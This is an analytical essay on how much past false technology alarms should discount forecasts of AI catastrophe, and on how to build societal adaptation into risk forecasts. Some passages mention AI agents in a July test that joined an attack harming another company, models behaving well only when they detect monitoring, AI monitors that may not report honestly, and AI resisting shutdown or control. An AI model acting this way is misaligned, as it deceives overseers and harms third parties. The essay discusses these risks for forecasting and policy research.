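Past false alarms are only weak evidence against catastrophic AI risk. They are a good reason to ask whether a forecaster has accounted for how people will respond, and they help in judging warnings about fraud and fake news. But a list of failed warnings can't show how often warnings come true, and none of the five alarms was about a technology that might work against the people trying to control it.

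### The argument from past alarms

Experts have often warned that a technology would bring disaster, and society has usually coped. Most people can't check technical claims about AI, but they can look at how similar warnings turned out, so it seems sensible to give warnings of an AI disaster little weight.

Concern about AI rose sharply in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the resignation of a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, replied that such warnings came in "terms we have heard before" and called the fear of rogue machines a panic. Sinha mainly objected to the metaphors people use for AI, but the remark also appeals to the history of earlier alarms.

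Using past false alarms to judge AI risk is an example of what forecasters call reasoning from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. But people have also worried about things that then happened. Some critics of AI warnings cite coffee, which alarmed kings and queens centuries ago. That example shows only that some warnings turn out to be wrong. It is also a poor example, because the rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them.

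People who fear AI sometimes also infer too much from past cases. They point out that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that they are wrong about AI.

### What five failures can show

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance from a short record. If *k* of *n* past warnings came true, and the forecaster knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will come true is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five false alarms, the chance is (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 1 in 7. That is much lower than the 1 in 2 that the rule gives with no record, but it is still high if the warning is about a catastrophe.

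Laplace's rule works only if the five alarms are a fair sample. Suppose 10% of alarms come true in one world and 80% in another. Someone who draws five alarms at random will find five failures 59% of the time where most alarms are false, but only 0.03% of the time where most are true. Five failures would be strong evidence that most alarms are false, because they are more than 1,800 times as likely in that world. But someone who goes looking for failed alarms will find five in either world, so finding them is no evidence of how often alarms come true.

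Y2K, spam, photo manipulation, identity theft and online radicalisation are not a fair sample of past technology alarms, because people remember them partly for the gap between warning and outcome. They also weren't all simply false alarms, since identity theft had far more victims than officials said and social media contributed to violence against minorities.

Anyone who counts past warnings of human extinction will find that all of them were wrong, because if one had been right, nobody would be alive to count them.

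Even a fair sample of past alarms would provide only a starting point, which good evidence about AI itself can easily outweigh. A chance of 1 in 7 means odds of 1 to 6. If new evidence is ten times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 10 to 6, a probability of about 63%. If the evidence favours safety just as strongly, the odds become 1 to 60, a probability of less than 2%.

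The argument is stronger when it identifies a mistake that past forecasters made than when it counts false alarms. Forecasters who worried about spam and identity theft overlooked the email providers and banks that could protect people. If AI forecasters have overlooked similar defenders, their risk estimates are probably too high for the same reason. Readers can check a forecast for this omission even if the earlier cases were selected unfairly. Finding it would justify correcting that forecast, but not discounting every warning.

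### A review of 88 supposed false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner checked how many supposed false alarms really were false. They collected 88 health and environmental cases from books, articles and interviews that someone had called overregulation or a needless scare.

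Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later science had shown with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national agencies, and finally on journal articles.

| Result | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
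| The science was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated the supposed risk | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Only four of the 88 cases, or less than 5%, were false positives by this definition, but some of the other alarms were also wrong. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but it wasn't counted because no regulator had acted on it. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the list would contain 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, but at least one of the 11, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, did injure many women.

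Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published an earlier version of the analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that they had called many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. In one case, they had treated an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that fears of dioxin were justified. The 2013 list also counts monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe.

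The criteria also make false positives hard to find, because proving that something is harmless usually takes longer than raising a doubt about its safety. Hansen and Tickner favour precaution. They conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced", and the European Environment Agency's project was meant to show the harm done by neglecting early warnings. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

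Their most useful finding holds despite these objections. Even if only half of the 28 risks they called real were real, critics would still have dismissed 14 real dangers. The list included ozone depletion, which would have become catastrophic without the treaties. A list of false alarms compiled from memory is therefore likely to include real dangers.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a fairer sample of 31 public controversies over technology and health between 1948 and 1971. They came from a list that another researcher had compiled without selecting for failed warnings. Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. That means 58% were valid, though with so few cases the underlying rate could be from about 40% to 75%.

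Mazur found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. Heavy publicity made no difference to how often they were right. Warnings about AI come from scientists, campaigners and the companies that sell it, so his finding doesn't clearly count for or against them. His cases were also about health, and none threatened everyone at once.

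The swine flu alarm of 1976, one of the four false positives, shows that relying on a reference class can also lead people to exaggerate a danger. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. Officials believed that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. The US government set aside $135 million for vaccines and vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came and the vaccinations led to some deaths.

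### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Some correct warnings had little effect for decades. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain did not ban the last types of asbestos until 1999. Asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year in Britain because the diseases take decades to develop.

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Workers who made the additive soon began dying of lead poisoning. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the harm to the public would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before people noticed it. The US government let sales continue and did not ban the fuel for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

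Henderson was right about the hazard and about how slowly society would respond. The harm was gradual and hard to trace, and the companies that could have stopped it were profiting from the product. Society did eventually cope with both asbestos and leaded petrol, but we can infer little from that about how many people were harmed first.

These cases can't show how often warnings are right either, because they are as biased a sample as a collection of failed warnings. All 14 case studies in the agency's first volume of late lessons were about hazards on which governments acted too late. The editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but found none suitable.

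### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for treating AI like earlier technologies. They call AI "normal" because they think people can stay in control of it and its largest effects will take decades. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

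Their argument is based on the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. Companies have to turn a new ability into a product, and customers then have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity because factory owners had not yet redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

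Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness protects people from dangerous mistakes, because an organisation won't trust AI with important decisions until the AI has done well at smaller ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tries to steal them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

They call a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled the question.

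For misuse, they would put most of the defences outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, but an email filter or a browser can still block the fraud. Past alarms support this part of their case best. Their analysis excludes military AI.

The argument has limits because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter named after the essay. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They were replying to Thompson (2026), who accepted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI would change jobs slowly but thought its unexpected abilities could justify unusually strict regulation.

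That July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" something broke the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take that possibility seriously and want society to become much more resilient. They also report that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents, and they see this as a sign that AI can't yet do open-ended research by itself.

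### The case that it is not

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) centres its forecast on recursive self-improvement. In its scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company, then the rest of AI research, and far surpasses human abilities by the end of 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, the developers slow down. In the other, they keep racing and the AI kills almost everyone.

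The forecasters have since moved their dates both later and earlier. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that their original method had "huge weaknesses" and added new methods, which brought the dates slightly closer.

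The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good at research that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep it.

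The record of past forecasts of AI's abilities gives little reason to discount such forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) had all expected slower progress, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But these were forecasts of progress, and a forecaster can be right about an ability and wrong about the harm it will cause, as many people were with computers and photographs.

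AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without making its goals match theirs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the disagreement to opposing worldviews that each seem obvious to the people who hold them.

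### Where the comparison may break down

Some of the defences against spam and deepfake pornography took many years to arrive. Suppose a defence against a dangerous use of AI takes three years. If the AI's ability doubles every year, it will grow eightfold in that time. If it doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates for the length of programming task that AI can complete, it will grow 512-fold.

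Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that harm depends on how people use AI, which changes more slowly than the technology itself, and that defenders can use the same tools. This reply is convincing for hospitals and airlines, but less convincing for criminals, who don't need approval to use AI and only have to succeed once.

Some mistakes may also be impossible to undo, and nobody can learn from one that kills everyone. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one over 50 generations would be about 40%, and the safety record would look perfect until one happened.

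The best reply is that smaller failures usually come first and give people time to act. The July 2026 break-in partly supports this because it happened during a test, but the test harmed another company. An AI that behaves well only when it detects signs of monitoring could also pass every test. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem and note that researchers can examine the inside of an AI model, an advantage engineers never had over spammers.

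Another difference is that copies of one AI model may all fail in the same way. Suppose a company has three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks. One attack in 1,000 gets past all three if they fail independently, but one in ten does if they all miss the same attacks. Most of the agents in the July test joined the attack, so having copies of a model check one another may add little protection. Kapoor and Narayanan want defences spread across society so that no single failure is decisive, but this will help less if most of them rely on the same few models.

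Spammers also adapted to defences, but they were not much cleverer than the engineers who stopped them, and they depended on email continuing to work. An AI more capable than its overseers might not have either limitation. Developers could use other AI systems to watch it, if they could trust those systems to report what they found.

### Which AI risks resemble the past cases?

Past alarms are much more useful for some AI risks than for others.

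| AI risk | Closest past cases | How much they help |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and spam | Spam, identity theft | A good deal, because banks and email providers still have reasons to act |
| False pictures and propaganda | Photo manipulation, online radicalisation | Somewhat, though average effects can hide rare, serious harm |
| Failures in systems that depend on AI | Y2K | Somewhat, because engineers can test for faults they know about |
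| Break-ins using software flaws | Spam, Y2K | A little, because attackers adapt and every organisation has to install repairs |
| Engineered diseases | None of the five | Very little |
| Loss of control over AI | None of the five | Almost nothing |
| Human extinction | None possible | Nothing |

Loeb (2026) similarly argues in *New Initials, Old Issues* that Y2K can't show whether AI will end the world, but does show how people come to depend on computers they never see. The computer scientist Robert Bemer warned in 1971 that two-digit years called for "extreme caution", nearly three decades before they caused trouble. Loeb suggests that companies may be creating similar problems now by building AI into banks, telephone networks and the oil industry to save money.

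Even the more useful comparisons could become outdated. People have resisted most propaganda so far, but that propaganda came from other people, not from AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's powers of persuasion and forecasting have already failed or soon will. It describes biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. A new disease could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine, and experience with spam filters and bank refunds offers little guidance for dealing with that.

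Useful evidence about loss of control has to come from AI itself. Researchers can test whether models deceive their developers and whether safeguards still work on more capable models, and they can track whether incidents like the July break-in become rarer. Some of the results may be reassuring. Until they are, the estimated risk may still be serious even after a large reduction for past false alarms. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and cut it tenfold because of earlier false alarms would still put it at 1%.

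## How can adaptation be built into an AI risk forecast?

A forecaster can build adaptation into an AI risk forecast by splitting the path to harm into steps, estimating each step with and without a response, and saying who would have to respond and how soon. This still involves guesswork, but readers can then check the guesses about people as well as those about technology. Some AI forecasters already do part of this. The method suits harms that happen often, such as fraud, and works badly for a disaster that could happen only once.

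### From capability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. It describes five steps that lead to harm: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to more users, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact.

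Most efforts to control the most advanced AI act on its development and spread. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or let people use it only through the company's own servers. Bernardi and colleagues expect such controls to become less practical as AI gets cheaper. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Adaptation takes as given what AI can do and who has it, and acts on the later steps.

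They illustrate this with a criminal who uses AI to write personalised phishing messages to a company's staff. In their fullest version, the company makes weapons. If a message fools an employee, the criminal gets into the company's computers, which is the initial harm. The criminal may then sell the weapon plans to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

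The company could make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' names and contact details (avoidance). It could train staff to recognise phishing, let only a few people open its most sensitive files, and require colleagues' approval each time (defence). If the criminal steals the files anyway, false documents planted among the real ones could mislead the buyer. Governments could also give weapons engineers reasons not to work for the buyer, who often needs their unwritten knowledge to use the documents (remedy).

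A forecaster who predicts only that AI will write better phishing messages leaves out what happens after someone sends them. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how well the adaptation measures they discuss would work, so the forecaster has to find those estimates elsewhere.

They also argue that society has to keep assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying those out while measuring the results. They define resilience as the capacity to repeat this cycle. A delay at any step holds up the rest. For example, people understood the dangers of smoking for decades before governments did much about them. With AI, even assessing the risk may be slow, because using a model often leads to harm less directly than smoking leads to lung cancer.

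### How long defenders have

When an AI capability first appears, only a few companies can afford to build a model that has it. A couple of years later, a model with the same capability may run on a good gaming computer. In between, defenders know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

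Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new capability private for longer, and forecasters can do so by predicting the capability before anyone builds it. Toner favours both, but opposes trying to stop the spread of AI permanently. As the computing power needed for a given capability shrinks, governments would have to monitor more and more people, and the controls would become less effective.

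Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the adaptation lag. Suppose that an AI model learns to find flaws in hospital software, that anyone can download an equally good model two years later, and that hospitals need three years to replace the software. If they start when the first model appears, criminals will have a year to attack. If a forecaster predicts the capability a year ahead, and the hospitals believe the forecast and start then, they will finish in time.

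Toner suggests uses for the buffer such as teaching the operators of power grids and water systems about AI attacks, and stockpiling protective equipment in case of a new disease. She isn't an expert on either subject and offers these ideas only as a sketch. Much of this work doesn't involve AI, so it can start before anyone has built an AI defence.

### A scam in numbers

For a harm made up of many separate attacks, a forecaster can combine the steps in a simple formula:

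Yearly harm = attempts × share that pass defences × share of those that succeed × loss per success × share not recovered

Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the share that get through or the share of those that then succeed, and remedy reduces the remaining loss.

Suppose criminals send one million scam messages a year. Filters let 20% through, 0.1% of those succeed, each victim loses $1,000, and nobody gets any money back. The 200,000 messages that get through produce 200 victims, who lose $200,000 in total. AI then makes the messages so cheap to write that criminals send ten times as many. In the rows below, the success rate stays at 0.1% and the loss per victim at $1,000.

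| Situation | Attempts | Share that pass | Share not recovered | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 million | 20% | 100% | $0.2 million |
| More attempts, no response | 10 million | 20% | 100% | $2 million |
| Better filters, and banks recover 30% | 10 million | 4% | 70% | $0.28 million |
| Criminals learn to beat some of the filters | 10 million | 10% | 70% | $0.7 million |

In this example, the speed of society's response matters almost as much as its quality. A forecaster who extrapolates only the number of attempts will predict a first-year cost of $2 million, while one who assumes that society adapts immediately will predict $0.28 million. If the filters and the banks take six months to respond, the cost is half of each figure, or $1.14 million in total. If they take three months, it is $0.71 million.

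The formula can mislead if one step affects another. For example, better filters probably catch the clumsiest messages and miss the most convincing ones. If the messages that still get through succeed twice as often, the yearly harm with the response in place is $0.56 million instead of $0.28 million. Errors also multiply, so a forecaster who puts each of the first four quantities at half its true value will underestimate the harm by a factor of 16. A range therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

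### What attackers do next, and what defence costs

In the last row of the table, criminals get more messages past the filters and the harm rises to $0.7 million. They could also respond to better filters as spammers did, by sending more messages. If they sent 50 million instead of 10 million, the harm would be $1.4 million, even though the filters worked as well as before. They might also switch to text messages, so a forecast about scams should cover every channel.

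The forecast should also include the defenders' costs. If the filters and the banks' investigations cost $500,000 a year, the total with the response in place is $0.78 million, not $0.28 million, and it rises to $1.2 million after the criminals adapt. That is still well below $2 million, so the response is worth paying for. Refunds to customers are another cost if the bank pays them from its own money rather than from money recovered from the criminals.

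### Forecasts in pairs

A conditional forecast states the response it assumes, and comparing forecasts made with and without that response shows how much it would change the risk. The best AI example concerns biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts and 22 general forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

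The median expert put the ordinary risk at 0.3%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to evade and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk.

They were much worse at predicting when the danger would arrive. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. A pair of forecasts can therefore be good even when the date attached to them is wrong. In this case, the mistake would have made the buffer look at least five years longer than it was.

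In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used paired forecasts for a much wider range of dangers. They asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, both under "business as usual" and with "pragmatic mitigations". The survey had three rounds so that the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers.

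Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, only five were still above 10%, but none fell below 5%. The average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers.

These estimates are less precise than they look. More than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. If losses are summed over the five years, spam would nearly have qualified, since it cost almost $20 billion a year in the United States alone. The mitigations were also vague. The experts read only that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. Nobody could check later whether the assumed response had happened.

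With only two figures, a forecaster also can't separate ordinary adaptation from prevention that a warning prompts. A forecaster could add a third figure for the harm if people adapted without a warning. In the scam example, email providers might improve their filters anyway, while banks might act only if a warning forced them to. The harm would then be $2 million with no response, $0.4 million with the filters alone and $0.28 million with both the filters and the banks' response.

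Many forecasts give only one number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The underlying survey, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about a disaster that killed more than 10% of humanity. These estimates already include whatever the experts expected governments and companies to do. Someone who thinks the danger is small could answer 2%, and so could someone who thinks it is enormous but expects a strong response. The second person would strongly object if governments treated the answer as a reason to do less.

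The same survey asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Forecasters could also ask how likely a catastrophe is if a government restricts a release by a certain date, and how likely it is if none does.

Forecast questions about how a response would change the risk need careful wording, because society often responds when the danger is already high. If legislators require DNA screening only after someone nearly causes an epidemic, the years with a screening law will tend to be dangerous ones. An honest forecaster might then give a higher risk with the law than without it, even though the law reduces the risk. To avoid this, the question should ask forecasters to suppose that the law takes effect on a given date whatever else happens.

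AI could make paired forecasts much easier to produce. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

### Who has to act, and how soon?

Forecasters should name an organisation that can reduce the harm and explain what it would lose by doing nothing, because "society will adapt" is too vague to check. In the scam example, an email provider that did nothing could lose customers. A bank might have no reason to trace stolen money unless it had to refund the victim.

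For most AI risks, the people in danger are different from the people who can act. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated users and the public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, but at most moderately responsible for dealing with them. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. A developer that slows down to make its product safer bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A forecaster who expects developers to respond should therefore say what will make them respond, such as a law or the fear of being sued.

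The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that each organisation tends to invest too little in resilience because everyone shares the benefits. It sorts resilience measures into those that help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, and become less vulnerable to the next one. Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, a company could add a second login check, isolate infected computers, restore its files from offline copies, and report the incident so that others can learn from it.

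The report also finds little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI, so a forecaster can't look up a figure like the 4% in the scam example. Measures can also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff couldn't get to work.

The lag is easier to estimate if the forecaster splits it into stages. In the scam example, the six months might consist of two to notice the new messages, one to agree on a response and three to install it. Past cases suggest a rough range. Complaints about spam eased within two years of the alarm, but the American law against publishing deepfake pornography came more than seven years after journalists first reported on it. Forecasters also have a worse record on this kind of question than on AI's abilities. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting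 alpha is running out*, points out that a well-known 2021 forecast of AI progress got most of its technical predictions right and most of its political and cultural ones wrong.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, pays more attention to responses than most forecasters do. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the main stage of training its next model by six weeks. A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought the true delay was slightly longer. The company's other research continues during the delay.

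The group's model has produced estimates for other measures too.

| Response | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training one model | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
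| 60–90-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to study superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated that a much stricter measure would gain a year. From January 2027, companies would use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable.

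All of these are conditional forecasts with a clear response and a clear actor. But they measure time gained, not harm avoided, and the time helps only if defenders use it. In the scam example, each day without a response costs about an extra $4,700, so three more days to prepare would save about $14,000 if the email providers and banks used them.

### Scoring a warning that worked

The 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*, by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, founded the field of the same name. It proposed judging a prediction by how closely it matches what happens after people react to it. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate and so cause the default, which makes its prediction look accurate.

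Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to score a warning. In the earlier example, a technology would cause 60 units of harm if nobody published a forecast. A forecast of 40 was exactly right, but 40 units of harm occurred. A forecast of 100 would have frightened people into preventing 50 units, so only 10 would have occurred and the forecast would have been 90 too high. A forecaster who wants a good record will publish 40, even though publishing 100 would prevent more harm.

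*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* notes that a score can reward either accurate predictions or predictions that push events in a chosen direction. But rewarding forecasters for preventing harm would give them a reason to exaggerate, and people would soon learn to ignore them.

A conditional forecast avoids the choice. The forecaster can say that harm will be 60 units if nobody acts and 10 if people take certain precautions, and both statements can be true. But only one of the two conditions will come about, so the forecaster should decide beforehand how to score the other. For the invented scam, the published forecast might include these points:

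- If nobody improves the defences, criminals will send 10 million messages in the coming year and victims will lose $2 million.
- There is a 60% chance that email providers and banks will respond as in the table within six months. If they do, victims will lose $1.14 million in the first year and $0.28 million in the second.
- If more than 10% of the messages still get through after eight months, the response has fallen short and the forecaster will publish new figures.

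With these chances, the expected loss in the first year is about $1.5 million. The forecaster can score the 60% forecast separately with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the response comes and 0 if it doesn't. The score is 0.16 (0.4 squared) if the response comes and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

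Suppose victims lose only $270,000 in the second year, and critics call the $2 million warning a false alarm. If criminals sent 9.5 million messages, 4% got through and the banks recovered 30% of the money, the forecaster was nearly right about the hazard, and losses were lower because of the response. If criminals sent only about a million messages and the defences never changed, victims would have lost about $200,000, and the forecaster was badly wrong about the hazard. Because the two totals are so close, we need the number of attempts to tell which explanation is right.

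An email provider could estimate part of what would have happened without a response by running last year's filter on a sample of this year's messages. The estimate would be imperfect because criminals wrote this year's messages to beat the new filter.

Early indicators let forecasters correct mistakes before harm occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes a mid-2025 randomised trial that tested whether AI models make people better at laboratory work. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that if a later trial found AI made people five times better, the chance of an outbreak would be twice as high. Anyone who repeats the trial will therefore know in advance how much such a result should change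 the forecast.

### Can adaptation become an excuse?

A forecast of adaptation can make itself wrong, just as a warning can, because officials who read that society will adapt may conclude that they don't have to do anything. If the email providers see a forecast of $0.28 million in losses and decide that the scam is a minor problem, they will leave their filters unchanged and victims will lose $2 million.

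Including adaptation in a forecast carries a real risk, especially where the companies that would have to pay for the response are also telling everyone not to worry. But leaving it out is risky too. If a forecaster predicts losses of $2 million every year and the actual losses are always far lower, people will stop listening, perhaps just before a year in which nobody responds.

A forecast that gives a lower risk on the condition that society adapts is harder to use as an excuse for inaction, because it lists what somebody has to do. The forecaster can put the condition in the same sentence as the figure, so that anyone who quotes the figure alone is plainly misquoting. Toner, who relies on adaptation more than most, warns readers not to relax and thinks every serious threat will need several large, urgent projects.

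A forecaster who expects a strong response to AI risks should also be able to say who is paying for it, because spending is a test of whether people mean what they say about adapting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts up to £4 million in grants from Britain's AI Security Institute for protecting society. The charity that controls OpenAI pledged $25 billion to AI resilience and other causes. By comparison, companies have pledged $500 billion over four years to a single data centre project, Stargate. The report concludes that known spending on resilience is still small compared with the possible harm.

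### Harms with no second try

The scam formula works because scammers make millions of attempts. Email providers can see what gets through this month and block it next month, and nobody loses everything while the providers learn. In a disaster that killed most people, the share recovered would be zero and the lag would be infinite.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because this seems to improve the decisions. They suggest that regulators could limit such automation until an AI system has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines, and that the law could require human approval for important decisions. As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, as competition authorities break up harmful monopolies. But this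 remedy works only if someone notices the problem while the government still has enough control to act.

Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument for the same reason. People have long dealt with criminals who get better tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Lifland wants to stop anyone from building AI that could end humanity until developers know with high confidence how to make it safe. The AI Futures Project thinks this will take many years of slower progress.

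Practice on smaller threats may help a little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that dealing with today's AI cyberattacks will teach people how to handle more dangerous ones later. The lessons are likely to be about organisation, such as who calls whom and who can shut down what, and may not apply to an AI system that tries to avoid being shut down.

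For this kind of harm, the most useful forecast is the chance that a safeguard will be ready before the danger arrives. Suppose that chance is 70%, and the risk of disaster is 0.5% with the safeguard and 5% without it. The overall risk is then 1.85%. Raising the chance to 90% would roughly halve the risk, to 0.95%. The estimates have to come from tests of AI models and their safeguards before anyone relies on them, because nobody can check such figures by counting disasters.
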